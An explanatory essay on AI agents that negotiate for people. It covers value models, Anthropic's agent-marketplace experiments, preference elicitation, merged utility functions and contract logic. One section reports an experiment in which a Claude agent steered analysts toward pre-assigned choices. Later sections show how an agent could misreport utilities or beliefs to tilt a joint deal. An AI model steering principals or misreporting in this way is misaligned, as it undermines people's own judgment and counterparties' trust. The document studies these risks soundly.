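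They propose "thick models of value", a broad class of representations that put some structure on what can count as a value or a norm. Such a model should distinguish values from passing tastes, fads and addictions. It should represent shared norms and collective goods as well as individual wants. It should also carry over to new situations, so that people can trace a decision in an unfamiliar case back to values they have already endorsed. This last requirement matters most when the caterer offers the manager's agent a vegetarian menu that the manager never ranked.

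### Values as things to attend to

The best-developed example treats a value as an attentional policy, meaning the criteria a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. The manager might say that when she picks food for an event, she looks at whether everyone gets enough and whether people who can't eat the main dish get something as good. Her agent could check the vegetarian menu against both criteria. It could not have worked out what to check from "8 dollars over 10" or "look after the staff".

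Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman built Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for collecting such values. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they were attending to things such as whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgments form the links of a graph, and an algorithm uses them to find the values the group considers wisest.

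In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence for using the process to make group decisions on divisive questions. It is weaker evidence that the values describe how people choose, and it doesn't test whether an agent could use those values to bargain.

The method defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", and Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of something to exclude. Thrift probably isn't one of the finance director's values under this definition, though Bench-Capon's framework allows it. An agent negotiating with a caterer has to take price into account, so it would need a budget or a utility function as well as values.

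### Win-win negotiation

Edelman and colleagues fear that agents which only optimise their principals' preferences will fail to cooperate, and might escalate minor trade disputes into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, an announcement by the Meaning Alignment Institute, where several of them work, describes a conflict as a failed search for a deal that would satisfy both sides. It attributes such failures to searches that consider little more than whether one side will pay money or give up property. This is close to Rahwan's view, except that values, as well as goals, would widen the search.

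One proposal is that agents make value-based commitments to each other. Earlier research studied agents that disclose their utility functions or source code, but both methods suit only narrow kinds of software. An agent built on a language model could instead commit to certain values. The other side would then know what outcomes the agent cares about and how it will behave in situations the contract doesn't mention. For example, a caterer's agent might commit to making sure that nobody at an event goes hungry. If the oven then fails, the client can expect cold food on time rather than hot food late, even though the contract doesn't mention oven failures. Agents could also test a proposed deal by asking whether they could justify it to each party and to whoever has to enforce it.

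Nobody has built this part yet, and Edelman and colleagues present no negotiating agent, protocol or experiment for it. They leave open how to formalise a value-based commitment so that it guarantees cooperation, how to stop agents from falsely claiming principles, and how to assess an agent's integrity. So far, only the elicitation method and some related research exist, including simulated agents that learn norms by watching how a group behaves. In comparing the approaches, they call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

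### Could a utility function hold the reasons?

A defender of utility functions can say that the original 18 scores measured the wrong thing. The manager cares about feeding people on the day of the event, so her function should score that outcome instead of the delivery week. Two managers may rank the 18 deals identically even though one wants week 1 because of her event and the other because her budget expires at the end of that week. A function that also takes the week of the event as an input distinguishes them, because only the first manager's scores change when the event moves to week 3. With three possible event weeks, this function needs 18 × 3 = 54 scores.

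Edelman and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that preferences and utility functions can encode justifications only with impractically large sets of possible states. Ten more yes-or-no circumstances would raise the 54 numbers to 55,296. But that counts a separate number for every combination, and a utility graph needs far fewer if most circumstances don't interact. Their objection is therefore weaker than it first seems. Reasons still have a practical advantage, because the manager can say "the event is on Thursday" in a few seconds but would struggle to supply even the 54 numbers. A person could also see that a reason was out of date, which is hard to do with a score of 0.5.

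### Reasons as bargaining moves

Giving honest reasons can lead to a worse price. Once the caterer's agent knows that the event can't move, it knows the manager can't wait for a better price and may hold out for 12 dollars. The manager's agent might get her a lower price by falsely saying that she prefers week 1 but might manage with week 3.

Reasons differ in how easily the other side can check them. The manager can forward the invitation to prove the date of the event. If the caterer's agent claims that the firm never gives discounts because it believes in paying its cooks properly, the manager can perhaps find out what the cooks earn, but not whether that belief is the reason the price is 12 dollars. A deposit can't easily back such a claim, because nobody can later establish the firm's motive. Value-based commitments are therefore most believable when they imply specific conduct, but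 then an ordinary promise of that conduct might work as well.

The principal's own account may be unreliable too. Edelman and colleagues warn that social pressure affects how people describe their values, and that a user may accept whatever a model suggests. Their preferred method also relies on questions from a language model, so it carries some of the same risk.

### Who decides what counts as a value?

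Edelman and colleagues openly take a position on the structure of values. They compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. The comparison suits some rules, such as requiring a value to be a criterion for choices, but is less apt for a filter that removes slogans and ideology. A devout participant may consider obedience to scripture part of living well rather than a slogan that stands for something else. If the interview leads her to talk about trusted mentors instead, it may have uncovered her real value or replaced it with one that more people find acceptable. Her agreement at the end doesn't show which happened, because she might agree in either case.

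Designers have no settled theory of values to adopt instead. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that definitions of the task varied and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. The review's search ended in November 2023, so it doesn't cover thick models.

But preference orderings aren't neutral either. Edelman and colleagues argue that a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and needs some idea of what matters to people to choose a few. The original catering example, for example, covered only the manager's wishes about price, delivery and a discount, so it couldn't represent collection as an option.

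For an order like the manager's, most of the benefit comes from recording facts and goals beside the scores: 100 people, noon on Thursday, and how many of them are vegetarian. The caterer can check most of these entries, which make new deals possible and can be written down without a theory of value. They don't help when two goals conflict, as when the manager must choose between larger portions and a fair price for a small firm. Her agent then needs to know which matters more to her, and usually by how much.

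## How well agents capture what people want

A utility function, a ranking or a list of goals helps the manager only if it matches what she wants. Researchers can test this by asking people for their preferences separately and comparing the answers with the agent's guesses. They can also let agents trade and then ask people what they think of the deals. Anthropic has tried both methods on its own staff.

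### Project Swap

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Their agents, each relying only on a five-minute chat, negotiated on an open trading floor for books the employees would enjoy over the summer.

The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their principals' rankings on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. A random ranking would agree on 22 or 23 pairs on average. About one random ranking in five would match a single person's ranking at least that well, but an average over staff from six offices would rarely reach 61% by chance.

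So the agents had learned a little about what people wanted. If an agent swapped one of these books for another because it ranked the second higher, it would leave the person worse off about two times in five, assuming it was equally likely to be wrong about any pair.

That assumption matters because the measure counts every pair equally. An agent that identified a person's favourite book and shuffled the other nine would match 60% of pairs on average, and would serve somebody who wanted one good book very well. If an agent instead ordered those nine perfectly but put the favourite last, it would match 80% and might never bid for the favourite. The 61% figure could therefore come from an agent that captures a few preferences accurately or many poorly.

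Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about people, and better instructions on how to haggle would not have given an agent that knowledge, such as whether its principal likes biographies.

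### Project Deal

Anthropic's earlier marketplace experiment, Project Deal, took place in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic wrote the agents' instructions from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes each and covered prices as well as tastes. The 69 agents then listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals on Slack.

The company ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from only one. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants didn't know that the models differed until they had answered a survey.

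People with Opus, the stronger model, did better than people with Haiku. They completed about two more deals each. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a sizeable gap given that the median item sold for $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

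Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off. But the participants may have cared more about which things they took home than about a few dollars on the price. If so, some of the 11 who preferred Haiku's results were right to, and the price data didn't measure what they wanted. The sample of 28 people is too small to show whether this was the case.

The tone people requested had little measurable effect. Some told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard and start low. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic controlled for that, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one conducted all its business as a cowboy down on his luck, as its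 principal had asked. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste about as well as anyone could, but nobody had told it what he owned. A short interview can easily cover what a person likes without covering how much they would value another one.

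Everyone in both experiments worked for the company that makes the agents. The participants in Project Deal were also volunteers, and one told Claude that he wanted to seem nice and not a haggler, because he was trading with his co-workers. People outside the company, trading with strangers, might instruct their agents differently and might be less practised at telling a language model what they want.

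### Gaps that the model fills

An agent that doesn't know what someone prefers usually chooses anyway. In October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* described a test in which one of the publication's writers gave three Claude models the same 20 products and told them nothing about the shopper except a search phrase. He asked each model for "coffee beans" 50 times. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times, calling it the safest choice for someone with no stated preferences. The three models did not agree on a product in any of six searches.

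This is an informal test by one person, but it suggests one reason the choice of model might matter so much. If the manager's instructions don't specify a menu, her order for 100 meals will reflect whatever the model treats as a safe lunch. She may then mistake that default for something she asked for.

A single relevant fact about the user can sometimes change an agent's default choice. Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* reports that shopping agents choosing between two hairdryers picked the cheaper one in 91% of runs. When the request mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, they picked the more expensive one in 51% of runs. The exact figures deserve some caution because Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm and ran the test with a company that has brands as customers. Such a test also can't show whether people with fine or colour-treated hair would have been happier with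 the more expensive hairdryer.

### Comparisons and conversation

Project Swap's agents relied on ordinary conversation about books, and did not ask people for utilities or for comparisons between particular titles.

For ten known books, comparisons would probably have worked better than chatting. Ranking ten things takes at least 22 yes-or-no answers, or five and a half minutes at 15 seconds each, so participants could have given their agents nearly the whole ranking in about the time they spent chatting. But an agent on a trading floor encounters books that nobody listed beforehand. Ranking 100 books takes at least 525 comparisons, whereas "I like long novels about unhappy families" gives the agent some information about all of them.

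Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, provide better evidence that descriptions in words carry over to new items. They compared two ways of recommending products, using six large datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. The first, collaborative filtering, predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. The second gives a language model, GPT-5, product descriptions and the person's past reviews, with no further training. Collaborative filtering needed roughly a million recorded interactions to match the language model.

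To find out why, Cruz and colleagues had language models extract thousands of characteristics from the text, along with each user's stated preferences about them. These lists predicted choices as well as the original text did. Their explanation is that reviewers mention characteristics that many products share, while a click records one choice without the reason for it. Using both kinds of data together gave the best results. However, reviewers have usually finished the book, and someone who buys lunch for 100 people once a year has no past reviews of such purchases to learn from.

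An agent can also combine general statements with choices between particular options. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) describes a method for helping people find what they want in a database:

1. The user states some preferences in general terms.
2. The program turns each statement into a linear constraint and finds a utility function that satisfies them all.
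3. It shows the user the items that score highest.
4. The user either stops or points to the best item shown, which adds new constraints, and the program returns to step 2.

Suppose the manager's agent uses the additive utility function and shows her two deals, both with the discount. She picks 12 dollars with delivery in week 1 over 10 dollars with delivery in week 2. The first deal scores half a point less on price and half a point more on delivery, so her choice implies that 0.5 × w(delivery) is greater than 0.5 × w(price). The agent can discard every set of weights that puts price above delivery.

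A database contains only things the user can have, but a negotiating agent doesn't know which deals the other side will accept. It may therefore use up its principal's patience by asking about deals the other side would reject.

### Asking only what the decision needs

An agent rarely has to learn all of its principal's preferences. If the caterer has ruled out week 1, the manager's agent can ignore six of the 18 deals, which eliminates 87 of the 153 possible comparisons between deals. Robu and Klein make the same point about a mediator, who can find a nearly Pareto-efficient deal without exploring most of each party's preferences.

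Asking people only selected questions can greatly reduce how much they have to reveal. In *Effectiveness of Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of items and may have to state a value for every bundle. When the auctioneer asked selected questions instead, the fraction of the full information that it collected shrank toward zero as the number of items grew. Bidders could also give approximate answers and refine them only when the outcome depended on it. For example, the manager could say that a vegetarian menu is worth between 9 and 12 dollars a head to her, and would have to think harder only if the caterer asked for a price within that range, such as 11 dollars.

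However, an auctioneer can question every bidder, so it can find out early which bundles nobody else wants. The manager's agent can question only the manager and has to guess what the caterer wants from the caterer's offers.

### When another question is worth asking

Each question takes the principal's time and attention, and may delay an urgent deal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. An agent that asks 50 questions about lunch may get the order exactly right but take more effort than ordering by phone.

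Decision theory offers a way to set the benefit of a question against its cost. A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does. For a principal with utility function u:

value of a question = Σₐ P(a) × max_d E[u(d) | a] − max_d E[u(d)]

Here a stands for a possible answer, P(a) for its probability, and d for a deal the agent could choose. E[u(d) | a] is the utility the agent would expect from deal d after hearing answer a. The first term is how well the agent expects to do if it asks before choosing, and the second is how well it expects to do if it chooses now. The agent should ask if the difference is greater than the utility lost by asking.

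The agent in the earlier example was unsure whether the manager's weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 or all equal. Without asking her, it would choose 10 dollars in week 2 with the discount over 10 dollars in week 1 without it, for an average score of 0.633. Asking which she prefers would get her 0.65 instead of 0.60 if the first set of weights is right, and still 0.667 if the weights are equal, for an average of 0.658. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.025.

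Asking the question is worth about 33 dollars. There is an even chance that the first set of weights is right, and only then does asking help, by gaining 0.05. On those weights, saving 400 dollars on the bill is worth 0.3, so 0.05 is worth about 67 dollars, and half of that is about 33. That surely justifies half a minute of a manager's time. If there were only a 10% chance that the caterer would accept either deal, though, the question would be worth about 3 dollars, and the agent might do better to find out first what the caterer would accept.

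An agent that values questions one at a time can stop asking too soon. Suppose having the staff collect the food, rather than having it delivered, would save the manager 100 dollars if two colleagues are free and one of them can drive, but would cost her an extra 150 dollars if either condition fails. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. If the agent asks only whether two colleagues are free and hears "yes", collection still has an expected loss of 25 dollars, so the agent would choose delivery whatever the answer. The same is true if it asks only about the driver, so each question alone is worth nothing. Asking both gives the agent a 25% chance of saving 100 dollars, which is worth 25 dollars.

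All these calculations depend on the agent's estimates of what its principal might want, and those estimates are least reliable when the agent knows least about her. Language models also differ in what they choose to ask about. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how such differences shape a series of questions. In that paper, the questioner judges which information is worth pursuing, even though someone else may need it. The manager might judge differently, since answering takes up her time.

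### Answers that the questioner shapes

A conversation meant to find out people's preferences can also change them. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, an article on the news site The Insider, reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional data analysts advised an imaginary farming cooperative with the help of a Claude agent. During the task, each analyst made four choices between two reasonable methods. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone.

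The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When the agent disagreed with an opinion they had already given, they changed their minds 60% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments had come from.

Anthropic had deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, and people may have firmer opinions about food than about how to measure a farm's productivity. Even so, the result complicates any test that compares an agent's guesses with what people say they want, because an agent could score well by persuading people to want what it had guessed. A careful experiment would have people rank the options before they talk to the agent, and perhaps again a week later to see how consistent their rankings are.

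### Higher stakes

A mistake in Project Swap left somebody without a good book, but a mistake in a supply contract or a treaty may bind a firm or government for years. Firms and governments also negotiate with opponents who have a strong reason to mislead them, whereas Anthropic notes that it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. A government also has no single set of preferences to discover in an interview, because its ministries want different things.

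Companies have begun to use agents for larger sums where the aims are easier to state. According to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, Microsoft and the bank BNY had their agents negotiate the price of a US Treasury security. Microsoft's treasury department described the limits of a satisfactory deal to its agent. The two sides could confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way, and people approved the trade before it went through.

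Human approval makes up for some of what an agent doesn't know, since the manager could have rejected the second snowboard. But she sees only the deal her agent brings her, and can't compare it with the one a better-informed agent would have found. In Project Deal, people who saw both models' results side by side still had trouble telling which had served them better.

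## Agreeing on a shared objective

Two agents with explicit utility functions could combine the functions into one and let a single joint agent maximise the result, so they may not need a list of terms. Suppose the office manager and the caterer are planning a year of lunches. No contract can cover everything that might happen that year, but an agent with a combined utility function could still score its options if an oven failed or an event moved. In principle, the parties would have to agree only on how much weight to give each side.

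Wei Dai (2008), in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with companies. Two companies that trade have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble keeping managers and staff working towards the owners' ends. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without that trouble by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, checking it once during construction, and handing over all their information and assets to it.

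### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem concerns several individuals and a planner who chooses for them. Each of them, including the planner, has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which means that they prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The planner must also be indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. The planner's utility function then has to be:

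u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here aᵢ is the weight on individual i's utility, and b is a constant that affects no decision. These conditions alone allow a negative weight. To rule that out, the planner must also prefer any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

Harsanyi thought he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the economist Amartya Sen later criticised the result as hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in Harsanyi's result describe how people choose between gambles, and their sum may not measure anybody's welfare. This problem matters less to a manager and a caterer, who want an agreement both can accept and don't need to prove that it is just.

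The theorem doesn't tell them which weights to use. With the utility functions from the earlier example, and weights that add up to 1, a joint agent would choose as follows:

| Manager's weight | Deal chosen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 12 dollars, week 3, no discount |
| 0.29 to 0.50 | 12 dollars, week 1, no discount |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 12 dollars, week 1, discount |
| Above 0.67 | 8 dollars, week 1, discount |

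Choosing the weights is therefore much the same as choosing the deal, so it saves no bargaining on a single order, though it could save a lot over a year of decisions. A weighted sum also tends to pick extremes. The deal at 10 dollars in week 1 with the discount is Pareto-efficient, but no weights make it the single best deal. At a weight of exactly two thirds, it ties with the deals at 8 and 12 dollars.

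A better-known version of the proposal also has a problem with extremes. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a story by Scott Alexander in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they merge into one AI that makes a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to splitting the universe because the merged AI could use each resource for whatever it suits best. But if a tonne of metal makes equal numbers of either product, and the merged AI values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, it will make only paperclips. To get a mix, the two AIs would need utility functions in which each extra paperclip or thumbtack matters less than the one before.

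### Weights without a common scale

"Equal weights" means nothing until the parties have fixed a scale for each utility function. If the manager's agent multiplied all her utilities by ten, equal weights would get her 8 dollars in week 1 with the discount. Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the outcome that the Nash bargaining solution selects.

In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Stuart Armstrong recommended normalising each function separately. The catering example already does this by scoring each side's best deal 1 and its worst 0. However, the result depends on which deals are on the list. Suppose a nineteenth deal is added, in which the food arrives after the event. It becomes the manager's worst deal and doubles the gap between her best and worst, while the caterer's scale stays the same. After normalisation, her scores for the original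 deals run from 0.5 to 1, so the gaps between them are halved. With equal weights, the joint agent now acts as if her weight were one third, and she loses the discount even though nobody would choose the added deal.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights are no longer good enough if the parties disagree about probabilities. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

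A robot with fixed weights can't follow that plan because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds.

Critch worked out what the robot should maximise instead. A policy is a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. He proved that a policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it maximises this sum at each step:

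w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability party 1's beliefs assigned to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility party 1 would expect from the agent's next action. The agent evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predicted the observations. If both parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the sum reduces to Harsanyi's.

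The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin that lands on party 1's side with probability w₁. Whichever party's side it lands on, the world works as that party believes, and that party's utility is the one that counts. An agent that tries to do well in this imaginary world will update the probability it assigns to each side of the coin after every observation, and those probabilities are the new weights.

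Suppose the manager and the caterer start with weights of 0.5 each and let a joint agent choose their deal on Monday. Neither cares about Saturday's weather, but the caterer gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the manager gives it 0.2. If it rains:

caterer: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

manager: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives weights of 0.8 for the caterer and 0.2 for the manager. If it rained again on a second Saturday after the same forecasts, the caterer's weight would rise to about 0.94. If the first Saturday were dry instead, the caterer's weight would be 0.2 and the manager's 0.8.

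At a weight of 0.2 for the manager, the joint agent chooses the caterer's favourite deal, and at 0.8 it chooses the manager's. Each side gets a utility of 1 if it was right about the weather and 0 if it was wrong. Each is 80% confident in its own forecast, so each expects 0.8. Under fixed equal weights, the deal might have been 12 dollars in week 1 with the discount, worth only 0.7 to the manager and 0.6 to the caterer, so both would agree in advance to let the weights shift. Dai had suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities, but an agent built that way would choose the same deal in any weather.

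Critch compares the arrangement to settling a bet, and as with any bet, the two sides can't both do as well as they expect. If the real chance of rain is 50%, each side will get 0.5 on average, which is less than either would get from the deal at 12 dollars with the discount. The policy is efficient only by the parties' own estimates, so they should find out why they disagree before adopting it. Critch assumes that they have done this, and that each knows what the other believes and still isn't persuaded. If the caterer had seen a forecast that the manager hadn't, the manager would want to see it too, and Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange.

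### Why the loser may leave

After a wet Saturday, the deal is worth no more to the manager than serving sandwiches. She accepted it because she expected 0.8, but she no longer does, and she may now do better by walking out and trying to negotiate delivery in week 1. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, think that contracts and treaties between parties with different beliefs will tend to contain implicit bets of this kind. They suggest that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still uphold the contract once they know who has won.

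Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent in a simple simulation of a frozen lake, represented as a grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it had a 20% chance of slipping to the wrong square on each move.

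When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given eight straight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the first party had been certain of them. Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would rate its prospects at each step. The second party's rating stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed, and the first party's weight dropped permanently to zero because that party had considered failure impossible.

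Desai and colleagues recognise that a party may be tempted to end the cooperation when its prospects fall. The simulated parties could not leave, so the test shows when they would be tempted but not how often they would give in.

Some parties might never sign. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one side and ignores the other can be Pareto-efficient, and his formula leaves out what each side could get without a deal. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the later paper, doubted that people would insist on efficiency, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours the other side. The same reviewer thought that people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. For example, the manager may well think rain is unlikely but be unable to say whether she means a probability of 0.2 or 0.3.

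### Misreporting

A party can gain by lying about its utility function. The forum post *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* suggests that agents begin by sharing their values. A commenter objected that an agent could send an altered version to tilt the outcome in its own favour. Requiring both sides to commit to their stated values before sharing them would help only partly, because each could still guess the other's values and adjust its own statement to suit.

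Normalisation stops the manager's agent from multiplying all her weights by ten, but it doesn't stop subtler lies. Her true weights on price, delivery and the discount are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the caterer's are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If her agent can guess the caterer's weights, it can report hers as 0.61, 0.21 and 0.18, which are slightly higher than the caterer's on price and delivery and lower on the discount. If the joint agent weights the two sides equally, it then chooses 8 dollars in week 1 without the discount, which is worth 0.8 to her and 0.2 to the caterer. Reporting her true weights would have got her at most 0.7. The lie also lowers the total value, since 10 dollars in week 1 with the discount would be worth 0.7 to her and 0.6 to the caterer.

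Shifting weights does not remove the incentive to lie about beliefs, although another NIPS reviewer thought it would, because a party gains weight by predicting well. In the rain example, the caterer gains by reporting a 55% chance of rain instead of 80%. It still gets its favourite deal if Saturday is wet, but if Saturday is dry it now gets 12 dollars in week 1 with the discount, worth 0.6, instead of nothing. By its real beliefs, it expects 0.92 instead of 0.8, while the manager's expectation falls from 0.8 to 0.56. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he has not solved.

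### Verification and shared concepts

Dai argued that two AIs could check a new AI as they built it more easily than they could prove to each other what code they were already running. That seems right, but the check only shows that the new AI will maximise the agreed function. The manager's agent could watch every step of the construction and still not know whether the caterer's side had stated its half of the function honestly.

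Inspecting the other agent directly may be impossible for now. *Why Should We Expect AIs to Coordinate Well?* points out that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. It compares two AIs reading each other's source code to two people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of unlabelled numbers. In theory, two such agents could find the parts of their networks that encode what they want and average the outputs of those parts, but that would take much better methods for interpreting networks. A utility function that a principal has written down for her agent is easier to inspect, though she may have written a false one for the inspection.

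The agents may also have different concepts. The post on sharing values splits the task into two steps, in which an agent conveys first its concepts and then how much it values the things they describe. If the manager's function scores whether "the staff are happy" and the caterer's agent has no such concept, giving her function a weight of 0.5 doesn't determine what the joint agent should do. Critch's framework reduces this problem by letting each party describe the world in its own terms. The parties need to share only a list of the joint agent's possible actions and observations. But the joint agent has to maintain two models of the world, and each party has to understand the other's model well enough to know what it is agreeing to.

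### Keeping the agreement going

A merged objective has no effect unless some agent keeps pursuing it. In Dai's first version, the new AI gets all the assets, so neither of the original AIs has anything left to withdraw. In his second, the AIs stay separate and rewrite themselves to share one utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that each has done so. He noticed that this might stop working once only two groups were left, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

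A manager and a caterer can't rewrite themselves, and they won't hand over the office and the kitchen for the sake of a lunch contract. They could give a joint agent a limited job and budget. Critch and Russell have similar uses in mind, such as an office assistant that a team controls together or a security system that several companies share. The manager could still refuse to accept the food, or switch the agent off after a wet Saturday. Taking away the switch would make her promise more credible, but then she couldn't stop the agent if it had the wrong utility function. A deposit would let her keep the switch but make it costly to use, provided that somebody could tell whether she was breaking the agreement or correcting a mistake.

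## Agreements as obligations in logic

A manager and a caterer who each keep their own goals need a record of what they owe each other. One long-standing approach is to write that record as logical statements about who must, may or must not do what. Supporters want a program to be able to use the contract and a list of events to work out what each party owes at any moment and whether anyone has broken the agreement. Critics reply that experts have to translate contracts into logic by hand, and that many terms people care about have no exact definition.

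### Must, may and must not

Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in 1951, adds three operators to ordinary logic:

- O(p): p is obligatory
- P(p): p is permitted
- F(p): p is forbidden

Obligation, O(p), is enough to define prohibition, F(p), and permission, P(p). Forbidding p is the same as requiring its opposite, so F(p) = O(¬p), and p is permitted if its opposite isn't obligatory, so P(p) = ¬O(¬p). In the standard version of this logic, O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal situation, meaning one in which all parties do what they should.

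Ronald Lee's *A Logic Model for Electronic Contracting* (1988) is the usual starting point for applying this logic to agreements between computers. Lee's approach adds named parties and specific times to von Wright's operators, since "It is obligatory that 100 meals arrive" doesn't specify who must bring them or when. It also matters who can demand performance. *A Logical Model of Directed Obligations and Permissions to Support Electronic Contracting* points out that duties in trade contracts typically hold between two parties, as when a buyer owes the seller money for goods. If the manager owes the caterer 1,200 dollars, only the caterer can excuse her from paying.

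### "Deliver in week 1; if late, refund 10%"

Contracts often specify what a party must do after breaking one of their terms. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that simple deontic logic mishandles it. Let w mean that the caterer delivers in week 1, and r that it refunds 10%. The contract and the facts are then:

1. O(w): the caterer must deliver in week 1.
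2. O(w → ¬r): it must be the case that if the caterer delivers in week 1, it gives no refund.
3. ¬w → O(r): if the caterer is late, it must give the refund.
4. ¬w: the caterer is late.

In every ideal situation, the caterer delivers in week 1 and delivery in week 1 means no refund. So lines 1 and 2 imply O(¬r), and the caterer must not refund. But lines 3 and 4 imply O(r), and it must refund. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both obligations, so an ordinary late delivery makes the contract contradictory.

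Moving the operator in line 3 to the front, to give O(¬w → r), removes the contradiction but makes the clause useless. No ideal situation includes a late delivery, so any statement of the form "if the delivery is late, then..." is automatically true in all of them. The contract would therefore also imply that the caterer must, if late, charge the manager double, and it would imply nothing about what the caterer owes her once the food is late.

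One repair makes the duty conditional. O(r | ¬w) means that the caterer gives the refund in the best situations where delivery is late. The logic now needs to rank situations instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. Delivery in week 1 with no refund ranks highest, late delivery with a refund ranks lower, and late delivery without a refund ranks lowest. The duty not to refund applies only to deliveries in week 1, so it no longer conflicts with the duty to refund late ones. The designer must still add a rule for when a conditional duty becomes an actual one, because a rule that is too permissive can bring the contradiction back.

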